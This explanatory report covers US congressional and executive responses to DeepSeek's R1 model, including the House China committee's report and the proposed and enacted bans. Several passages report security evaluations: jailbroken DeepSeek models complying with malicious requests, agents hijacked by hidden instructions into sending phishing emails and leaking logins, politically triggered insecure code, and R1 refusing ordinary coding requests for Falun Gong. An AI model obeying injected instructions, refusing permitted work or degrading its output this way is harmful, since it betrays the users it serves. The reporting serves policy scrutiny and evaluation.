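# How the US Congress responded to DeepSeek: the House China committee's report and the proposed bans

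## DeepSeek's release and how Congress can respond

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems, cost users a small fraction of the price and was free for anyone to download. Within three months, members of the US Congress had responded with two bills and an investigative report. One bill would keep DeepSeek off government devices, and the other would cut American AI off from China. In the report, a House committee on China accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, copying American models and using restricted chips. By December 2026 neither bill had become law, although a defense law and a Homeland Security order now bar DeepSeek from much of the federal government.

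### The company and the model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he and two university classmates had set up in 2016, and High-Flyer paid for the research. Liang had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors before the United States restricted their sale to China. American reporters and lawmakers usually call High-Flyer the parent company, though Liang personally holds the controlling stake, which was about 67 percent in November 2026.

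R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had brought this approach to market with its o1 model in September 2024 (Gupta and Reddie, 2025, *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*). DeepSeek reproduced the ability and published its method. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the team started with V3-Base, the raw version of a general language model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem 16 times and earned rewards for correct answers in the required format. Training then made it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for that problem. Training at this stage used no worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational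 Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But it wrote badly and mixed Chinese with English, so the team added further rounds of training on readable examples to produce R1.

DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, thought o1 was probably still somewhat better, since laboratories tend to publish the tests that suit their own models, but judged the two comparable for most uses. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1, at $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $60 per million of output, according to VentureBeat, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to profit margins, because DeepSeek sold close to cost and OpenAI far above it, so the price alone was weaker evidence of a technical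 leap than it appeared.

The training cost caused more argument. DeepSeek claimed to have spent just $5.6 million and to have used a couple of thousand reduced-capability chips, as The Hill reported. That figure covered chip time for training V3, the model underlying R1, though many people took it for the cost of building R1 from scratch. Epoch AI checked it against the published details. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, at 3.7 days per trillion on 2,048 chips, takes roughly 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Turning V3 into R1 cost perhaps another $1 million. Epoch AI found no sign of underreporting, but its estimate leaves out salaries, overheads and earlier experiments. Confino (2025), in *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices*, wrote that on closer examination the training may have cost more than it first appeared. Both can be right, because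 the final run could be cheap even if the whole research program was expensive.

On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, fell 16.86 percent. The fall erased $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) also reported steep falls at Broadcom and the chipmaker TSMC. Investors feared that if a good model needed so little hardware, the huge sums American companies were spending on it might be a mistake. Confino noted that technology stocks had mostly recovered by 6 February.

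The worry in Washington lasted longer. Since 2022 the United States had been trying to slow Chinese AI by withholding the best chips, yet DeepSeek had still come close to the frontier. Its chatbot had also overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, so many Americans were now typing questions into a Chinese service.

### Three ways to use DeepSeek, and where the data goes

Most people use DeepSeek through its app or website, which sends whatever they type to the company. In its current privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it collects, processes and stores their personal data in the People's Republic of China, and that it may share the data with public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. American companies reserve similar rights, but China's national security laws can compel a company there to disclose the data it holds. Accounts differ on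 what DeepSeek told its first users. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis writes that the policy in force at R1's release did not say where the data went, but BGR quoted a sentence from the company's privacy page stating that the data was on servers in China.

Software developers can instead pay for DeepSeek's application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send text to the model and receive its answers. A person using such a program may never see DeepSeek's name, but the text still reaches DeepSeek. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) requires the developer to tell end users how their personal information is handled and to have their consent or another legal basis for passing it on. DeepSeek's own privacy policy does not cover these users. The terms do not specify a server location, but they place the contract under Chinese law.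 This route is the hardest for a government office to notice, because blocking the DeepSeek app does not block another company's app that uses the same model.

The remaining option is to download the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, under the permissive MIT license, so anyone may run it on their own computers. Prompts then stay on those computers instead of going to DeepSeek. A cloud company can also host the model and sell access, in which case the data goes to that company. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs powerful hardware, but DeepSeek (2025) released six smaller models alongside it, some of which can run on a good laptop.

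Running DeepSeek's weights on one's own computer resolves the concern about data reaching China, but not other concerns. Christakis cites tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran in 2025 on downloaded DeepSeek models, with no connection to the company. When testers used well-known tricks to get around the safeguards, the DeepSeek models complied with 94 to 100 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models tested. They also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Because these behaviors are part of the downloaded model, a rule aimed at unsafe or censored models still applies to it, while a rule meant to stop data reaching China has little effect. Much of the later argument over drafting is about which of these rules Congress wanted.

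### Distillation

Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains the weaker one on the answers. The technique is standard, and DeepSeek used it openly to make the six small models from R1. It can also be very efficient. Epoch AI points out that about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others were enough for the fine-tuning step in R1's own training, which may be why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from its customers.

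DeepSeek (2025) lets its API customers train other models on the outputs they receive. OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, and soon after R1 appeared it alleged that DeepSeek had used them. In a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that V3-Base had been trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. They said they had not deliberately included such material in the last phase of that training. Their denial covers only the base model and that one phase.

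### The chips

Export controls are rules, administered mainly by the Commerce Department, that forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them. Four Nvidia chips are relevant to the DeepSeek case.

| Chip | What it is | License required for China from |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data-center chip introduced in 2020 | 26 August 2022, by letter to Nvidia; general rule issued 7 October 2022 |
| H100 | Its much faster successor | The same dates |
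| H800 | An H100 with slower links to other chips, made for China | 23 October 2023, under a rule issued on 17 October |
| H20 | A chip with far less computing power but fast memory, made for China after the 2023 rule | 9 April 2025 |

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast data transfer between chips. Nvidia slowed the transfer, kept the computing power and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. According to Epoch AI, an H800 exchanges data with other chips at around 100 gigabytes a second in a common training operation, compared with 225 for an H100. The slower rate is a real handicap for a model like V3, which has hundreds of specialized parts ("experts") spread over many chips, with only a few working on any given token. DeepSeek's engineers partly compensated by having chips calculate while they waited for data and by sending each token to experts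 that were close together. Even so, the chips did only about 23 percent of the arithmetic they were theoretically capable of.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using link speed as a test for export controls, which brought the H800 under them. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was weak for training but good at running finished models. It stayed legal to sell there until April 2025, and that July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licenses for it.

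A Chinese company could lawfully buy A100s until August 2022, H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, so the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using for V3 do not prove smuggling. An accuser has to show that the company bought chips after the relevant date or had H100s, which Nvidia could never freely sell to China. Gupta and Reddie mention that US officials were reportedly looking into whether DeepSeek had better hardware than it admitted.

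### What Congress can do

The House set up its Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023 and renewed it two years later. The committee can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, publish findings and recommend policy. It cannot amend a bill, send one to the House floor, ban a product or punish a company. Its recommendations have effect only if another committee or a government agency acts on them.

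When a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the standing committee or committees responsible for the subject. Most bills go no further because the committee never votes on them. The House and the Senate must pass the same text before it can go to the president, so sponsors often look for a colleague in the other chamber to introduce a companion bill, a matching text that can be considered at the same time. A companion bill shows support in the other chamber, but it does not remove any of the required votes.

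Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, every year for more than six decades, and members often try to attach measures to it that would never get floor time of their own. A proposal can become law this way, often in a narrower form, while the original bill stays in committee. The 119th Congress, which received both DeepSeek bills, ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and a sponsor in the next Congress has to reintroduce it and start the process over.

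Lawmakers who wanted DeepSeek off government phones could follow the example of the ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in a year-end spending law, which President Biden signed in December 2022. The law left the removal rules to the White House budget office, which ordered agencies to act in February 2023. That may explain why Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, dates the ban to 2023. The ban was modest and covered only the government's own equipment, unlike the separate 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. Nover, in *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*, expected the DeepSeek bill to work in much the same way as the device ban. The comparison is imperfect, though, because users can download DeepSeek's R1 model and run it without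 the company, which they can't do with TikTok.

On 27 January 2025, the day of the crash, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, but that a cheaper way of building AI would be "a positive", as Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) reported. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill to cut AI ties with China on 29 January. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, announced the device bill on 6 February and formally introduced it the next day.

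That same day, a reporter in the Oval Office asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. He said no, and added that AI was going to be much less expensive than people had thought, which he called "a very good development" (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan*, 2025). Nobody asked him about either bill, though both would need his signature. The Select Committee published its report, "DeepSeek Unmasked", on 16 April, a week after the government restricted the H20.

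## The House committee's report, its evidence and the replies to it

"DeepSeek Unmasked" has eleven pages of text and 43 notes. The Select Committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, released the report together. The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers, very probably copied American models, and appears to run on restricted chips.

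The report took most of its evidence from press reports, security companies and an industry analyst. CyberScoop said the report endorsed several claims that had surfaced in the preceding months. The committee added Chinese company filings on who controls DeepSeek, meetings with American AI companies, and a letter from OpenAI. The report's notes list the filings and the letter only as documents on file, so outsiders cannot check them.

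### Data sent to China

The committee wrote that DeepSeek collects chat histories, device details and the way a person types, and sends this data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission blocked China Mobile from operating in the United States, and the Defense Department lists it as a Chinese military company.

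Nobody disputed that the data went to China. The committee cited DeepSeek's privacy policy and wrote that the company sent the data there "by its own admission". The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), went further and accused DeepSeek of covertly sending the data to the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese law can compel a company to hand data over, but the committee gave no instance of DeepSeek handing any over.

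Feroot Security, a private company, found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked to the carrier China Mobile. The committee relied on reports of this finding by ABC News and the Associated Press in February 2025. It conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but in the next paragraph it wrote that DeepSeek's use of China Mobile "ensures" that Americans' data is on networks the Chinese government controls. The code shows that a connection could take place, but not what passed through it. The committee also claimed, citing BGR, that DeepSeek's encryption was weak. That is a more ordinary security problem, because anyone able to intercept the traffic could read it, whether or not the Chinese authorities were interested.

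This finding applies only to DeepSeek's own services, not to downloaded weights. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models with the refusals removed, invited readers to run the model at home and watch their network traffic, and predicted that they would see nothing leave the machine. Hartford accepted that sending sensitive material to DeepSeek's app or API was a real risk.

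### Censorship

The committee wrote that the chatbot alters or suppresses 85 percent of its responses on politically sensitive topics. The figure came from Promptfoo, a startup that tests language models for weaknesses. Its co-founder Webster described the test in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. Promptfoo gave R1 prompts on subjects that the Chinese authorities were likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, and counted refusals. Kowatek's *DeepSeek’s AI avoids answering 85% of prompts on ‘sensitive topics’*, a reposted news story, gives the total as 1,360 prompts, and the 1,156 in Webster's title is exactly 85 percent of that.

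Promptfoo chose its questions for their sensitivity, so the result does not measure how often DeepSeek censors answers in general. The committee's report applied the result only to sensitive questions, but the committee's press release omitted that limit, stating that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated" to suppress content on democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. A reader of the release would conclude that DeepSeek tampers with nearly every answer, whatever the subject.

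DeepSeek's refusals were inconsistent even on sensitive questions. Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, another repost, reports that Ars Technica's reporters tried some of the same prompts as Promptfoo and got detailed answers where Promptfoo had received a canned refusal.

Citing WIRED, the committee distinguished between a filter on DeepSeek's service, which deletes answers as they appear, and bias built into the model itself by training. Only the trained bias remains in a downloaded copy, and at first many people thought there was little of it. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) connects this belief to a wave of local versions and to the Indian government's decision to allow DeepSeek on Indian servers. It recalls that experts had noted that a locally run R1 answered questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan that the website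 refused.

Tests in 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, showed that some bias remains in the weights. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that, on one set of political questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for American models. In November 2025 CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. In Chinese, it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1, and both agreed with roughly 26 percent of the talking points. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model the center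 had tested. CAISI measured agreement while Promptfoo measured refusals, so CAISI's results neither confirm nor refute the 85 percent figure, but they do support the committee's broader claim that the problem is partly in the weights.

However, the censorship does not always pass to models built from those weights. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, described researchers asking a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The model said there was no evidence the camps existed. A second model, distilled from the first, said evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

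### Security tests of the downloaded model

The committee offered little evidence on whether the model itself was unsafe to run. CAISI supplied much of that evidence on 30 September 2025. Besides the tests of harmful requests, it examined agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Representative LaHood hoped the results would win more support for the device bill, according to Axios' *AI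 standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

Hartford called the evaluation a "hit piece". He objected that CAISI had used private tests that outsiders could not repeat, and had found no backdoor or spyware in the weights. He also argued that weak safeguards are common in open models, and that CAISI hid this by leaving out Llama and Mistral, two other families of downloadable models. That objection is only partly fair, since CAISI did include gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Hartford saw a commercial purpose in the evaluation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave that suspicion some support by announcing the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Such promotion is a reason to want independent tests, but it does not explain the twelvefold difference.

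In November, the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of whether the full R1 model wrote less secure code depending on who the code was for, a detail irrelevant to the task. Its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations of that detail, and ran every version five times. Another language model graded the 30,250 responses for security flaws. R1 wrote seriously vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt contained no such detail, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, though it is closer to 43 percent, or about eight percentage points.

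R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it. The researchers were running the raw weights, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals. They thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write bad code. They tentatively suggested that training it to follow the party line had taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which affected unrelated work. They also checked their automated grader against a person's scores for 85 responses, and it identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time.

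### Distillation

The committee had its own evidence on distillation. American companies told it with "high confidence" that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and foreign banking channels to buy dozens of accounts with US model providers. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing sometimes resembled those of its own models. The committee concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models.

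The report's summary of findings calls the distillation "unlawful" and describes it as stealing, but the body identifies only a breach of the companies' terms of service. The committee quoted OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models but named no statute. Breaking a contract can expose a company to a lawsuit, and lying to open accounts might break other laws, but the committee did not make that case. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, noted that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July.

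DeepSeek's published account leaves much of OpenAI's charge unanswered. In the supplement to their September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek's researchers said that OpenAI-generated text in the training data came from ordinary web pages. That could explain why R1 sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, but it would not address the allegations that employees used disguised accounts or used OpenAI's models as graders.

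OpenAI also competed with DeepSeek, which charged much less. A month before the committee's report, OpenAI had sent the White House proposals to ensure that American-led AI prevailed over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Hartford argued that DeepSeek's real offense was to threaten companies that sell access to AI at high prices. A commercial motive does not make OpenAI's account false, and OpenAI could see its own usage records. But in April 2025 the public had only statements from OpenAI and other American companies to rely on.

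The accusations have since become more detailed. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo alleging that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, using "new, obfuscated methods" (Taipei Times, 2026). These included third-party services that disguised where requests came from and unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's products, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The same month Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Just Security gives those figures for the three companies combined, not for DeepSeek alone.

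In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). DeepSeek's competitors were the first to make this accusation, and it has gained the most support of the committee's four findings.

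### Chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted from export" to China. The committee relied on an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Could Nvidia have sold it to China without a license? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until August 2022 |
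| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

On these numbers, Nvidia could have sold up to 50,000 of the 60,000 chips lawfully. The word "currently" obscures this, because the H20, which made up half the total, had needed a license for only a week when the committee published its report. The committee was still recommending that the government extend controls to the H20. It would be much harder to explain how DeepSeek could have got the 10,000 H100s lawfully, but the figure is an outside estimate of what DeepSeek could use, which might include chips it rented abroad. The committee recommended new controls on remote access, which suggests it thought the existing rules on such use were too weak.

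The older chips are the only ones DeepSeek has acknowledged using. In the Nature paper and its supplement, Guo and colleagues reported training R1 on 512 H800s, after preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s. Their account covers particular training runs, so it does not rule out other chips elsewhere in the company.

As evidence of smuggling, the committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to DeepSeek in violation of US export controls. According to the headline of the Reuters article it cited, however, Singapore had charged them with fraud, in a case that the media linked to Nvidia chips. So the charges were not for breaking US export rules, and the connection to DeepSeek came from press coverage.

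The committee also pointed to the large share of Nvidia's revenue booked in Singapore, although less than 2 percent came from goods shipped there. Nvidia says in its filings that customers use Singapore for invoicing and have the products delivered elsewhere. That is a plausible reason for the gap, but it does not show where every chip ended up. Nvidia has continued to deny wrongdoing. According to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress around the start of December 2026 that the company had broken no trade laws, though his testimony dealt with a different customer, Megaspeed.

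### What the committee recommended

Most of the recommendations were about chips. The committee wanted more money for the Commerce Department's export control office, tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, rewards for whistleblowers, and closer scrutiny of sales through places such as Singapore. It also wanted to let Nvidia export chips to countries with a high risk of smuggling only if the chips could verify their own location. To help AI developers prevent distillation, it wanted a federal agency to write security standards. In a second group of proposals, the committee asked national security agencies to track Chinese progress toward highly advanced AI and plan for surprises.

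Recommendation 10 mattered most for the bans that followed. It called for "a federal procurement prohibition on PRC-origin AI models" and for keeping such models off government devices. This went well beyond blocking an app, since it would cover a Chinese model running on an American server with no connection to China. The committee cited national security risks and China's strategy of winning market share with cheap, open models. Its findings on data could not support a ban that covered models run this way. The evidence of bias in the weights was more relevant, although the strongest tests of the weights came later.

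### From one app to models inside American products

The committee wrote to Nvidia on the day it published its report, and Moolenaar based a letter to Secretary Lutnick, sent on 28 January 2026, on Nvidia's documents. He wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models far more efficiently (House Select Committee on China, 2026). As evidence he quoted a statement in an internal Nvidia report that V3 had needed only 2.788 million hours of H800 time. DeepSeek had published the same figure in the same words in December 2024, so the Nvidia report may partly repeat public information. The Nvidia report also supports DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on H800s.

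Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by helping DeepSeek. DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and looked like an ordinary commercial laboratory, and Nvidia said it wanted to promote AI development and improve its own products. Moolenaar argued that this made the problem worse. Chinese military hospitals and planning units had reportedly since adopted DeepSeek's models, and if Nvidia could not foresee military use, he reasoned, other exporters could not reliably promise to prevent it. He therefore asked for strict enforcement of a new rule that allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to Chinese customers provided the military did not use it.

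The letter also presented some of the 2025 findings as more certain than the committee had. The committee had called distillation "highly likely", but the letter stated as fact that DeepSeek steals intellectual property. Moolenaar also cited CrowdStrike's tests, writing that R1's code was "consistently" more vulnerable for certain groups, although CrowdStrike had found a difference only on average. He reported that CrowdStrike could not determine the cause, but left out its view that deliberate sabotage was unlikely. On this basis, he argued that Chinese models could become a security risk throughout American industry, and asked the Commerce Department to propose rules for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

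In April the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, opened an investigation into American companies that build on such models, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen accused both companies of building products on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, they acknowledged that businesses chose these models for good commercial reasons, including lower costs and easier customization.

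The committees published their findings on 20 November 2026 as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Airbnb used versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months, though it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model. Airbnb and DoorDash ran the models without paying the Chinese developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use them. The committees accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)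 reported. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking by the three companies in the parts of the report it reviewed.

The chairmen's main fear had become dependence on Chinese models. They compared them to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove, and warned that models would be harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt and rename them. They also cited breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

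Price makes the dependence harder to avoid. In 2025 CAISI had found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less. By spring 2026, DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier but cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The chairmen therefore put an American open-weight alternative first among their proposals. They also called for an "AI bill of materials" to show buyers which models a product contains. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. That would extend the restrictions to private companies, whereas recommendation 10 had covered only the government's own purchases and use.

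## The bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices, and the bans adopted instead

Two months before the Select Committee recommended keeping every PRC-origin model out of government, Representatives Gottheimer and LaHood proposed a much narrower ban. Their bill, H.R. 1121, is about two pages long and names one company. It has stayed in committee, while a defense law and a Homeland Security order have imposed their own bans, some of which cover software that the bill probably would not have covered.

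### What the bill requires

The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) would give the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek from their information technology. The director would have to consult the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of CISA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The bill sets no deadline for agencies to carry out the standards, so OMB would set one, as it did with TikTok.

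Agencies would have to remove any "covered application", which the bill defines as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from High-Flyer or a company it owns. The bill does not define "application", but the chatbot clearly qualifies, whether on a phone or in a browser. The API is less certain, because it is a service and the bill mentions services only as successors. Downloaded weights probably don't qualify, since an agency that runs them on its own server is using a file of numbers with somebody else's software. Another company's product built on those weights is even less likely to qualify, because neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer provides it. OMB could try to read the definition broadly, but a contractor would have good grounds to object.

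The reference to High-Flyer creates another problem. Liang personally holds the controlling stake in DeepSeek, so it is doubtful that High-Flyer "owns" the company in the sense the bill requires. The bill covers the existing app by name, but if DeepSeek released a replacement under a new name, it could argue that the new app did not come from High-Flyer or a High-Flyer subsidiary. A court might well reject that argument as contrary to the bill's obvious purpose. The drafters could have ruled it out by naming DeepSeek as a developer, as Congress did ten months later in the defense law.

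The standards would have to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security interests and activities, and security researchers. An agency relying on an exception would have to document how it was reducing the risk. A government scientist who wanted to compare DeepSeek with other models for medical work might not qualify for an exception.

### Who supported it, and where it stopped

Twelve Democrats and six Republicans, including Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi of the Select Committee, introduced the bill. LaHood said it would take the app off federal workers' phones "while closing backdoor operations the company seeks to exploit for access", according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. Gottheimer warned that the Chinese Communist Party could get into officials' devices. The case for a ban held even without a proven backdoor, because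 the app already sent prompts to China and a careless official could type in something sensitive.

The Senate companion, S. 765, has the same definition and 60-day deadline, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Congress has enacted neither bill. The last House action listed in Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* is the referral to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on 7 February 2025, the day it was introduced. The House bill was still with that committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

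The bill met little organized opposition. No large American industry depended on DeepSeek's chatbot being on federal phones, and business groups became active only when later proposals threatened open models in general. The serious objections are about whether the bill was worth passing.

One objection to the DeepSeek bill is that it bans a single product when the problem is wider. An employee who could no longer open DeepSeek could still open Moonshot's similarly censored Kimi. Representative Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, proposed a broader ban in January 2026. The *Securing Federal Devices from Chinese Applications Act* (2026) would bar Chinese applications generally from federal devices, with exceptions that agency heads could grant. It went to the same House committee as the DeepSeek bill. A defense of the narrower bill is that a named product is easy to find and block, and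 nobody has to investigate who owns what. That defense is fair for apps but much weaker for models, because companies adapt and rename them.

Another objection is that the government did not need a new law. Governors had already acted quickly. Texas restricted DeepSeek first, New York banned it from state devices and networks on 10 February 2025, and Virginia followed a day later by executive order, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Federal officials could also act under a 2018 supply-chain law, which Homeland Security eventually used. But they were free to put off a decision, whereas the bill would have forced one by giving OMB 60 days from enactment. Homeland Security did not issue its order until more than 17 months after the bill was introduced.

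The third objection, that a model running on an agency's own computers sends nothing to China, has little force against H.R. 1121, which probably doesn't cover such models. It matters more for the bans that followed, which do cover downloaded models. Defenders of these bans can point to CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek are easier to hijack than American ones. That is a good reason not to use DeepSeek in an agent that can read and send email, but a weaker reason to forbid an analyst from using it to summarize public documents on a machine with no network connection. A flat ban covers both uses, which makes it simpler to enforce but rules out some harmless uses.

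### The defense law

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. Section 1532, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces in full, gave the defense secretary 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems and devices. From that date, contractors may not use such AI to perform Pentagon contracts, though they may still use it in unrelated business.

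The definition covers any AI, or successor AI, that DeepSeek developed. It also covers AI from High-Flyer and from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent, directly or indirectly. This fixes both weaknesses in H.R. 1121. The definition names DeepSeek itself as a developer, so coverage no longer depends on who owns the company. And because the law bans the AI and not just an application, it covers R1's weights on any computer, including one in Virginia with no connection to the company.

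The law is much less strict about other Chinese developers. Within the same 30 days, the secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance against AI from companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, are under those countries' unmitigated control or influence, or appear on either of two government lists, one of which names Chinese military companies. The secretary must also determine that the AI poses a risk to national security. If the secretary issues guidance, the ban on contractors automatically extends to that AI. Without such guidance, section 1532 does not prohibit a contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen.

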